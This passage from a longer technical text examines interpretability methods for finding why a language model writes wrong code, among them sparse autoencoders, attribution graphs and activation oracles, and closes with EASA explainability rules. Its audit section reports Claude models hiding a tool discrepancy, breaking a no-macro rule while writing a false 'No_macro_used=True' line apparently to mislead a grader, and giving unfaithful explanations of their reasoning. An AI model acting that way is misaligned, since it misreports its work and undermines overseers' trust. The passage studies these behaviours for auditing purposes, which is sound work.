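A low score for a safety requirement is a reason to check the code. According to Vitale and colleagues, either the model ignored the requirement, or it would have produced the same code without it. Running the program can show which. If the routine brakes at the required 25 metres, the code meets the requirement, though perhaps only because another part of the prompt implied it.

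A high score for an outdated comment is also a lead, but it doesn't show that the comment contains relevant information. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes how SHAP and LIME can give importance to inputs with no statistical link to what the model predicts. For example, a braking network might use the temperature of a radar to correct the radar's distance readings. The temperature would then get a score even though it carries no information about obstacles.

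To test such a lead, the reviewer could generate the routine 20 times with the original comment, 20 times with its number changed from 15 to 18, and 20 times with the comment reworded but the number unchanged. If 18 appears in most programs from the second set and in none from the others, the comment influenced the limit. If 15 appears in all three sets, the model did not need the comment to produce it, and she can repeat the test with both the comment and the old specification changed.

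## Looking for code errors in a model's internal features

Rerunning a model on changed prompts can show that an outdated comment led it to write 15, but not how the model's computation used the comment. Researchers with access to the model's weights can examine its activations. If some pattern in the activations reliably preceded wrong code, an engineer could get a warning before anyone ran the program, and perhaps a clue to the cause.

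### From neurons to features

Most individual neurons, each of which contributes one number to a layer's activations, are hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difficulty to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, or combination of values across many neurons.

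Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 0 |
| Loop | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Missing value | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If neuron 1 is −1, the cause could be a loop or a missing value. If neuron 2 is 1.73 at the same time, a loop at strength 2 explains both numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a list of such directions, called features, from a large sample of activations. Its encoder converts an activation x into a longer list of feature strengths, a. Its decoder adds up the active features to get an approximation of x, written x̂:

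- a = JumpReLU(x × W_enc + b_enc)
- x̂ = a × W_dec + b_dec
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in a)

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make the loss small. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate copies of x, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ determines how much each active feature adds to the loss.

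In the example, the encoder could measure how far the activation (−1, 1.73) points in each direction, which gives −1 for distance, 2 for loop and −1 for missing value. With a threshold of 0.5, only the loop feature stays active, and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (−1, 1.74). This copy is nearly perfect, and its one active feature adds a penalty of λ. Switching off all the features would remove the penalty but leave a squared error of about 4.

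The features come without names. Researchers label them afterwards, based on the texts that activate a feature or the tokens it makes more probable.

### A search through 26 layers

Tahimic and Cheng looked for features related to code correctness in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They used MBPP, a set of 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contained a description, three tests and the line "# Solution:". An answer counted as correct if it passed all three tests. Google DeepMind had already published autoencoders for each of the model's 26 layers.

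The researchers read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. On half of the problems, they compared each feature's average activation before right and wrong answers. They ranked the features by t-statistic, which divides the difference between the two averages by its statistical uncertainty. The best predictor of wrong answers had a t-statistic of 5.68. This is weaker evidence than it would be if they had tested only one feature, because the search covered several hundred thousand. If 400,000 features had no connection to correctness and their t-statistics followed a normal distribution, the largest would still be about 4.6.

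A fairer test is done on problems not used in the selection. Tahimic and Cheng set aside 10% of the problems for choosing thresholds and settings, and 40% for the analysis.

### An alarm for almost every answer

The researchers describe the error-predicting feature as a reliable alarm that could flag code for review. They base this on its F1 score of 0.821. But the model passed only 29.9% of the problems, so 70.1% of its answers were wrong. If the test problems had the same pass rate, a program that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.701 / 1.701, or 0.824, slightly higher than the feature's.

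| Feature | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts wrong answers | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Predicts right answers | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

On 1,000 problems, the alarm would flag about 690 of the 701 wrong answers, but also 292 of the 299 right ones. A reviewer would have to check 982 answers, and 11 of the 18 she could skip would be wrong.

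Tahimic and Cheng also conclude that the model represents errors but has no comparable representation of correctness, because the second feature's F1 is so much lower. The last column of the table contradicts this, since only the second feature beats its baseline. It flags 83% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. Both features have an AUROC of about 0.6, which is only slightly better than chance, and the base rate does not affect this measure.

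The feature's supposed meaning is doubtful too. It makes tokens such as "None" more probable, and the researchers interpret it as a detector of irregularities in wrong code. But at the last token of the prompt, there is no code yet to check. At most, the feature could reflect something about the problem that makes a wrong answer more likely.

*SAGE* (2026), which presents a vulnerability detector based on a sparse autoencoder, describes the same pattern in competing models. They tended to label almost all code vulnerable, so they scored low on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 for one that flags indiscriminately. The error-predicting feature has a coefficient of about 0.03, calculated from the counts above.

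### Why the score rises with temperature

Raising a model's temperature makes its choice of tokens more random. When Tahimic and Cheng raised it from 0 to 1.4, the alarm's F1 rose from 0.821 to as much as 0.986. Their explanation is that errors remain detectable however random the output is.

The base rate of wrong answers explains it better. Temperature affects only the tokens the model writes, and the researchers read the feature before the model writes any. The same prompt therefore produces the same activation at every temperature, and with an unchanged threshold, the alarm flags the same problems even though the answers change. An F1 of 0.986 requires a precision of at least 0.972, even with perfect recall. If the alarm still flags about 98% of the problems, the model must be failing at least 95% of them, which is plausible for a small model whose output has become very random. Flagging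 every problem would also give an F1 of 0.986 if 97.2% of the answers were wrong.

The F1 score also falls when a smaller share of the answers is wrong. In a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, the pass rate was 38.4% and the feature's F1 fell to 0.772, while flagging every answer as wrong would give 0.762. The researchers take the feature's score as a sign that it stays reliable after this training, but most of the score again comes from the share of wrong answers.

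### Steering the model towards correct code

A feature that predicts errors poorly could still influence the code. To test for such influence, researchers use steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

steered activation = x + α × direction

For this experiment, Tahimic and Cheng chose a different feature, the one that appeared more often with right answers than with wrong ones by the largest margin. They tried many values of α and settled on 29, which repaired the most wrong answers. In one case, the model had written a function meant to count how often each character appears in a text, but it returned zero for every character. With steering, the model wrote a working version.

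Steering repaired 4.04% of the wrong answers and broke 14.66% of the right ones. On 1,000 problems, that is about 28 repaired and 44 broken, so correct answers would fall from 299 to 283. The repairs are statistically significant, which shows that the direction affects the code, but a developer would be better off without steering.

The researchers suggest steering only when the alarm predicts an error. For that to help, more than 78% of the steered answers (14.66 / (4.04 + 14.66)) would have to be wrong beforehand, but only 70% of the flagged answers are wrong. If steering works as well on flagged problems as on the rest, the combination would repair about 28 answers and break 43.

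They also tried to make the code worse by steering with a feature that was more frequent before wrong answers. This required an α of 287, and the model just repeated the digit 8. The feature mostly promotes tokens that are variants of "eight", so it probably has nothing to do with errors.

Other forms of steering have had better results. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs to find which attention heads (components that move information between tokens) matter for security. They then steered these heads towards safety and correctness at once. Across five types of vulnerability, this lowered the rate of vulnerable code by 26.9% and raised functional correctness by 7.5% on average. The gain in correctness suggests that steering does not inherently cause the damage seen in Gemma, though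 the model and the task were different.

### Necessary for writing code at all

Tahimic and Cheng also removed the steering feature's direction from the model. They changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, so that none could write in this direction. This made 83.6% of the model's correct answers wrong, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated feature from the first layer. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code.

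The result supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that the direction represents correctness. Without the direction, the model wrote comments or nothing at all. The direction could simply help the model start writing Python, which would fit the finding that it promotes spaces, tabs and comments. If it represented correctness, removing it should mostly produce programs that run but give wrong results, such as a braking routine with the wrong limit. Counting how many of the broken answers still ran would help distinguish the two explanations.

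A stricter control would also help. The first-layer feature was unrelated to correctness, but it may also have had little to do with writing code. Researchers could instead remove features that are just as active whenever the model starts a function, whether or not the function turns out right. If removing them broke just as many answers, the direction would have no special connection to correctness.

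### What a successful edit can hide

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies in October and warned against treating a successful edit as proof of how a model normally works. They cite a 2024 example in which the edited direction had two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit transferred a signal from the first part to the second, changing the answer through a route the model did not otherwise use.

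An engineer can also make the opposite error and conclude that a model doesn't use a feature or concept when it does. Removing a feature may change nothing even though the model uses it, just as deleting one of two comments that each lead a model to write 15 may leave the 15 in place. An inactive feature doesn't prove that a concept is absent either, because a more specialised feature may have taken over part of its role. An engineer who finds a feature for "distance limit" switched off therefore can't conclude that the model ignored the limit.

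Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore want separate evidence that a feature's description predicts when the feature is active, that the model uses the feature, and that the feature is useful for a task. By their criteria, strong evidence for a description includes tests on similar inputs where the feature should stay inactive. To show that a feature plays a role in the computation, researchers also need to rule out effects from other pathways and from errors in the autoencoder's reconstructions.

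### Readable features from partly random autoencoders

Even features that seem meaningful may not match the concepts a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four leading types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, so an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well without finding the right features.

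The researchers then trained autoencoders on real activations, including those from layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer that contains Tahimic and Cheng's error-predicting feature. They compared normal autoencoders with versions in which parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The random versions scored almost as well as the normal ones on how understandable the features were (0.87 versus 0.90) and how well single features matched known concepts (0.69 versus 0.72), and slightly better on targeted edits (0.73 versus 0.72).

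One of these versions is less random than it sounds, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees during training. A turn that large can give a direction a similarity of 0.6 with any target, on a scale where 1 means identical. The results therefore cast more doubt on the usual scores than on the features themselves.

*SAE-Audit* (2026), a November study of predictions about clinical trials, supports autoencoder features on one point, their specificity. On passages written for a different feature's name, autoencoder features scored 2% to 4% accuracy, compared with 36% to 66% for neurons and random directions. A low score is better here because a specific feature should not respond to another feature's text. But about half of the random directions were active on any token, so this was an easier comparison than the one with partly trained autoencoders.

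### Directions that work on one benchmark only

An alarm for a braking project would have to work on code unlike the code used to build it. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested this without an autoencoder in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They computed a direction from the difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect programs, then used it to pick the correct program from four candidates, a task where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

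On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use external libraries, the best set-up picked correctly 71% to 77% of the time across four models. But averaged over all set-ups, accuracy fell from 52% to 35% when the researchers computed the direction from a version of MBPP instead, and to 22% when they used tasks written by a language model. The best place to read the activations also differed between benchmarks.

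Ribeiro and colleagues then tried to isolate correctness by adding a single bug, such as a changed constant, to a copy of each correct program. The new direction separated correct programs from their altered copies with 83.3% accuracy. On BigCodeBench's own candidates, which differ in many ways besides the bug, it succeeded only 19.6% of the time. A direction that distinguishes a limit of 25 from a limit of 15 in otherwise identical braking routines may therefore be useless for comparing two routines written independently.

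### Stronger detectors of wrong code

For a known target such as failed tests, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe on the original activations, which can combine information from all of them. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), Di Cicco trained such a probe on Qwen3-4B's activations for 444 programming tasks. Like Tahimic and Cheng, he read the activations at the last token of the prompt. His probe predicted whether the code would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, higher than the Gemma feature's 0.6, though on a different model and benchmark. After he removed the linear effect of prompt length from the activations, the probe still reached 0.842.

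Much of this signal could reflect task difficulty, since the problems ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco controlled only for length. Testing the probe within each difficulty level would show how much of the signal remains. A warning that a task is hard for the model is useful to a reviewer, but it doesn't identify an error.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis by Klassert (2026), tried to find faulty lines as well as judge whole programs. His best probes for whole programs reached an AUROC of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.96, but did less well on other kinds of task. The F1 measures how well the probes identify correct programs, so accepting every program would also score 0.96 if about 92% of them were correct. Among programs already known to be wrong, the three most suspicious lines included a faulty one in 81% of cases in the best setting. However,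 42% of the lines in one model's wrong programs and 17% in the other's counted as faulty. If the faulty lines were evenly spread, three random lines would include one in about 80% of the first model's wrong programs and 43% of the second's.

Autoencoder features have been somewhat useful for finding bugs in existing code. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on features from two small models. The classifiers reached an F1 of 0.89 on one set of Java functions, better than language models trained for the task. However, that set contained only 90 bugs, so the test covered about 36 functions, half of them repaired versions. On another set, the best F1 was 0.67, the same score as flagging every function would get when half of them are faulty.

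Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that it was giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after negative results on practical tasks (cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). Lamsiyah and colleagues still see a use for sparse autoencoders in exploration, when researchers don't yet know which concepts to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of one known error, while a sparse autoencoder's features might reveal that a model confuses metres with feet before anyone has thought to test for it.

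Finding such a concept would still not explain why the model wrote the code. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that models often represent a security flaw internally even as they write the insecure code. Similarly, a model could represent the conflict between 15 and the specification and still write 15. To find out why, researchers have to trace the computation from the prompt to the number. One way to do this is with an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another on the way to an output.

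## Tracing the computation behind a line of code

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token, such as the 15 in the braking routine. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features and the most likely next tokens. Its arrows show how strongly each node raised or lowered later ones. An engineer could follow the arrows back from 15 to see whether they lead to an outdated comment, the specification or neither.

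### How to build the graph

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's method, which has five steps:

1. Replace the MLPs. A second network, called a transcoder, learns to imitate their outputs with a few active features out of many. A sparse autoencoder copies activations, whereas a transcoder stands in for a step of the computation.
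2. Hold attention fixed. The graph uses the attention pattern that the original model produced for this prompt, and the same scaling factors.
3. Add error nodes, which contain the difference between the real MLP outputs and the imitation. With them, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.
4. Compute how much each node contributes to each later one.
5. Prune the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.

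The arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t has this value:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t), where w(s→t) = read(t) · J · write(s)

Here a(s) is the activation of s, and write(s) is the direction s adds to the residual stream. J describes how the fixed attention and scaling carry that direction to the target's layer and position, and read(t) is the direction t responds to. If s writes to several layers, its weight w is the sum over all of them. Because steps 1 and 2 leave only linear connections between features, the contributions add up to the target's total input. The target becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold.

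Suppose a feature that promotes the token "15" has a threshold of 1 and receives these contributions:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 15 in an old comment | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Distance in metres | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Limit of 25 in the specification | 4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Error node | | | 0.3 |

The total is 1.7, so the target feature is active. Without the comment it would be −0.1, so the graph predicts that suppressing the comment's feature would switch the target off.

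### What the graph leaves out

Nothing leads into an error node, so the computation can't be traced back past it. A graph can also show that information moved from the comment to the number. But because attention is held fixed, it can't show why the model attended to the comment instead of the specification, which may be what the engineer wants to know.

The replacement matches the model exactly in step 3 because the error nodes supply whatever is missing, so the match doesn't show that the two work the same way. Without these corrections, the largest transcoder for a small test model led to the same next token as the model in only 50% of cases, though Ameisen and colleagues had excluded the easiest ones. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour, but it often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

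Anthropic's researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", as they had predicted from the graph. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

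### CodeCircuit's graph for each line

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used attribution graphs to look for wrong lines of code. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, the small model that Tahimic and Cheng studied, wrote solutions to MBPP problems in Python and to versions of the problems translated into Java and C++. For each line, the researchers built a graph and reduced it to a list of measurements, such as the number of active features, the density of connections, the influence of error nodes and the model's confidence in the next token. They trained a classifier on these measurements to separate right lines from wrong ones.

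This table gives AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance. For each language, the last row shows the best result from methods that don't use graphs, such as those based on the model's confidence in its tokens.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on Java | Tested on C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9 | 62.2 | 57.1 |
| Java | 55.4 | 68.1 | 59.3 |
| C++ | 53.2 | 58.7 | 72.2 |
| Best method without graphs | 51.4 | 57.5 | 59.1 |

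Within one language, the graphs clearly do better than the other methods, but not well enough to save a reviewer much work. When the classifier is set to catch 95% of the wrong Python lines, it also flags about 78% of the right ones. Because 18.4% of the lines in the Python data were wrong, it would flag 175 wrong and 635 right lines out of 1,000. The reviewer could skip the other 190, of which 9 would be wrong.

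He and colleagues conclude that errors have universal signatures across programming languages. Classifiers tested on a language they weren't trained on score 53 to 62, which hardly supports this. The paper compares these scores only with those from the model's confidence in its most likely token, which are lower. But on C++, another of the study's methods that doesn't use graphs scores 59.1, about the same as the classifier trained on Java and better than the one trained on Python. The experiment also uses the same model and tasks for all three languages, so it can't show whether other models share the signatures.

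OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which lines were wrong, and the paper doesn't describe any check of those labels by people or by running the code. GPT-4o was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong too, so late lines are more likely to be labelled wrong even if nothing is wrong with them. Late lines also tend to have larger graphs, because more text comes before them, and the number of active features in the graph is one of the classifier's measurements. The classifier could therefore score above chance in any of the three languages just by detecting late lines.

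The paper doesn't compare its results with those of a classifier that knows only the line number, which would show how much line position matters. In Python, the AUROC rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He et al. attribute the rise to the richer activations of longer programs, but the labelling rule could produce the same trend.

The researchers also skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, which would exclude most real specifications. Even when the classifier flags a line correctly, its output doesn't include a reason, because it uses the shape of the graph and not what the features stand for. A flag on the line with the 15 would not point to the old comment.

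### One repaired binary search

For a single error, He and colleagues examined the features themselves. The model had written a binary search, which finds a number's position in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. If the middle value is too large, the upper limit must move below it, but the model wrote `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`.

Suppose the list is [20, 40] and the target is 10. The search first checks position 0, finds that 20 is too large, and sets `high` to 0. The loop runs while `low` is no greater than `high`, so it checks position 0 again and never stops. With `high = mid - 1`, `high` becomes −1, the loop ends, and the function correctly returns 0 as the place to insert 10.

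The classifier flagged the faulty line. In the graph for that line, the researchers found a feature that they interpreted as a "greedy matching" heuristic. When they set the feature to zero and reran the model, it wrote `high = mid - 1`.

This case shows that the feature influenced this line in this program, but not what the feature represents. It could have represented another standard form of binary search, which has a different starting limit and loop condition and correctly uses `high = mid`. If the model was almost undecided between the two endings, suppressing many other features might also have changed the line. He and colleagues mention further repairs made by strengthening features, but give no success rate or comparison with random features. They also don't report how often such edits break correct lines, which was the more common result when Tahimic and Cheng steered a version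 of the same model.

A stronger test would take several hundred flagged lines, use a fixed rule to choose which feature to suppress, and count repairs and new errors. It would then repeat this with random features of similar strength.

### How a Claude model added 36 and 59

Researchers can also use attribution graphs to test a model's account of its own work. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel routes. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

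When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They then traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation and found the same two routes as before. Its explanation was plausible and arithmetically correct, but unfaithful to the computation it had used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

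The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The last digit changed as expected, which supports their account of the last-digit route.

An engineer who asks a model how it got a stopping distance of 17 metres could likewise receive the textbook formula, even if the model used a different method. But this model explained its answer only after giving it, whereas a calculation written out first can affect the answer.

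### Comparing written reasoning with circuits

The addition example required detailed work on a single sum. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, automated a comparison for whole chains of thought in May. Their detector works as follows:

1. In each sentence, it selects a few tokens about which the model was uncertain and whose replacement would strongly affect what follows.
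2. It builds an attribution graph from these tokens and compresses it into a list of numbers.
3. It averages the model's activations over the sentence to get a second list, which represents the written text.
4. It links the sentences by order and similarity, once for each kind of list, and measures how much the two resulting networks differ. A large difference counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

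The detector's verdicts matched the human labels in 69% to 78% of cases on four sets of chains of thought that Llama-3.1-8B had written for FaithCoT-Bench. A language model that judged only the text matched them in 53% to 74%. An earlier method that traces every token ran out of memory on two of the sets with 80 gigabytes available. Tracing only selected tokens roughly halved the peak memory.

These scores may be less impressive than they seem. The benchmark's experts labelled about a third of all its chains unfaithful, so a detector that approved every chain would be right about 67% of the time if these four sets have a similar share. The experts also judged only the text, so the accuracy of a detector trained on their labels shows how well it predicts their judgments, not whether it detects a mismatch between text and computation.

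Each graph traces how the model wrote a sentence, not how it chose its answer. If a model settles on 15 because of an old comment and then writes a justification about dense traffic, the graphs for the justification could accurately show how the model composed it without revealing that the comment had determined the number. The detector also transferred poorly to and from the mathematics set, mostly keeping less than half of its F1 score, and the researchers did not test it on code.

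### Automatic descriptions of graphs

People usually have to group the features in a graph and name the groups by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) automates this work, using Llama-3.1-8B's own neurons instead of a transcoder's features. For each neuron, it calculates which prompt tokens activated the neuron and which possible outputs the neuron promoted or suppressed. It groups neurons with similar profiles, and a language model writes descriptions of each group. To score a description, another model predicts the group's inputs or effects from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values, where 1 is a perfect match.

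On questions like the one about Dallas, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for effects, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for human labels. The comparison favours the program because it writes several descriptions and keeps the highest-scoring one. The comparison also covers only eight groups in a task that researchers already understood well. For the group that people had labelled "say Austin", the automatic description of the inputs scored 0.44 and the human label scored 0.67.

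A high score means the description fits the group's role in the graph. If the graph omits the route that led to the 15, even an accurate description of the graph will mislead the engineer.

### Models that answer questions about activations

Another approach is to train a model to describe activations in words, without building a graph. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Claude Haiku 3.5 and three open-weight models to do this. Each copy, called an activation oracle, receives a question containing placeholders, where a program inserts activations recorded from the original model. An engineer could record the activations just before the 15 and ask the oracle what the number is based on.

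The training data consisted of about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after a passage. The researchers then tested the oracles on harder cases, using models that others had trained to keep secrets. One gave users hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word in only 21% of cases, though the best earlier method that examines a model's internals did so in 4%. The word did not appear in the prompt, so the oracle must have drawn on more than the visible text. For models following a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

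An oracle's answer about the braking routine could be wrong for several reasons. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. So the oracle might recover the old comment and guess that it mattered. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) quotes a warning from Karvonen and colleagues that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. An answer that omits the comment wouldn't rule out the comment's influence either, because a fine-tuned oracle can have blind spots for particular concepts, which is the subject of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026).

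The wording of the question also matters. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers ask an oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. They ask with the options in both orders and average the results, in case the oracle is biased towards the option listed last.

### Descriptions that a second model can decode

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, describe a model's activations without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. For three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60%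 to 80% of the variation in the activations. Anthropic used the method in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions, however. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The describing model normally starts by learning from summaries written by Claude, but the experimenters gave one version deliberately false summaries instead. After reconstruction training, this version accounted for 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for the normal version, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. For the normal version, 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% before that training. Both versions usually quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction.

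The Qwen model was small and the training data limited. Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 did better. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of those about details. A claim that the model took 15 from a comment is about a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which were more often true.

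The researchers also test descriptions by editing them. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that normally ends in "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the description into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something the model used, at least in those cases.

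### A wrong tool result and other audit findings

One audit case resembles the false work reports of coding agents. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that result.

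The researchers checked this with an attribution graph. In the graph, features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before the tool had returned anything. When the model wrote its answer, these features outweighed the one for the tool's 92. Both methods therefore indicate the same origin for the number. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it planned to deceive. This interpretation is less certain because the graph traces the number, not any intention to deceive.

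In another case, Mythos Preview was told to write a program without macros, but it used one anyway and added the line `No_macro_used=True`. The descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, an aim that did not appear in the model's written output. An engineer reading only the code would see a false statement but not this possible reason for it.

The descriptions have also helped researchers trace behaviour back to training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. A wrong braking limit could also come from faulty training examples, and engineers could not discover this from the prompt or the session log.

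To investigate why the model wrote 15, an engineer could read descriptions at several tokens before the number and look for a recurring theme, such as an outdated limit. She could then build an attribution graph, suppress the features that lead to the number, and compare the effect with suppressing unrelated features. If the code came from a commercial model whose weights are secret, she would have to ask its developer to do this.

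## What aviation certification asks of an explanation

Before a new system can fly on an airliner, its maker has to convince an aviation authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that it is safe. If the system contains a neural network, EASA expects explanations of its behaviour for engineers, investigators and pilots. If a language model only wrote ordinary code for the system, the main software standard requires evidence about the code and does not count the author's reasons for writing it as evidence.

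### Rules still in draft

EASA's objectives on explainability are guidance, not law. They appear in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, which companies can use until formal rules exist. This issue covers systems that assist people or work with them. It does not cover large language models, which are on the agency's longer-term plan.

EASA has since published two drafts, as it reported to a conference of aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026). On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, known as NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. On 3 June 2026, it published a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA accepted comments on this draft until 12 August.

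Comments on the 2025 proposal closed in March 2026, but EASA's responses were still pending in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, which will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation, had not yet appeared. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026 as the target date for the industry standard ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that American and European policies and verification methods still differ, so an explanation that satisfies one authority may not satisfy the other.

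### What engineers and investigators must be able to learn

The concept paper contains 19 objectives on explainability, EXP-01 to EXP-19. The first nine concern the people who develop, approve or investigate a system. The company seeking approval has to list these people, establish what each needs to know, and choose suitable explanation methods. At a minimum, EASA wants the explanations to clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help detect remaining bias, and help show that the system has no unintended behaviour. Its examples for image-recognition networks include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output.

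Explanations do not replace evidence that the system works. EASA considers them impractical without "learning assurance", its term for evidence that the data, training and testing produced the intended behaviour. It also concedes that learning assurance may not make a complex network transparent.

During operation, the system has to indicate its confidence in its outputs and monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions for which it was approved. To use an approved system at another airport, the company has to revisit the explanation methods and these monitoring functions.

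Accident investigators must be able to use the system's data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, see when communication with the crew deteriorated, and identify unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident. Recording must start automatically, no later than the system does. On an aircraft, the data must survive a crash and a long period without power, and investigators must receive the tools to decode it.

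These EASA provisions call for inputs and outputs, but not for a stated reason or a record of activations. That is a sound choice for a network with frozen weights and no randomness, because an investigator can use the inputs and outputs to rerun the same version, as she would for a driving model. For a planner like Alpamayo's, she would also need the random noise it started from, which EASA does not list.

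### What a pilot is told, and when

The other ten objectives concern end users, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. How much explanation they need while using the system depends on how EASA classifies it:

| Level | Example | Explanation during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Improved display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules |
| 1B, assistance | Assistant that proposes a diversion | Enough to support the pilot's decision |
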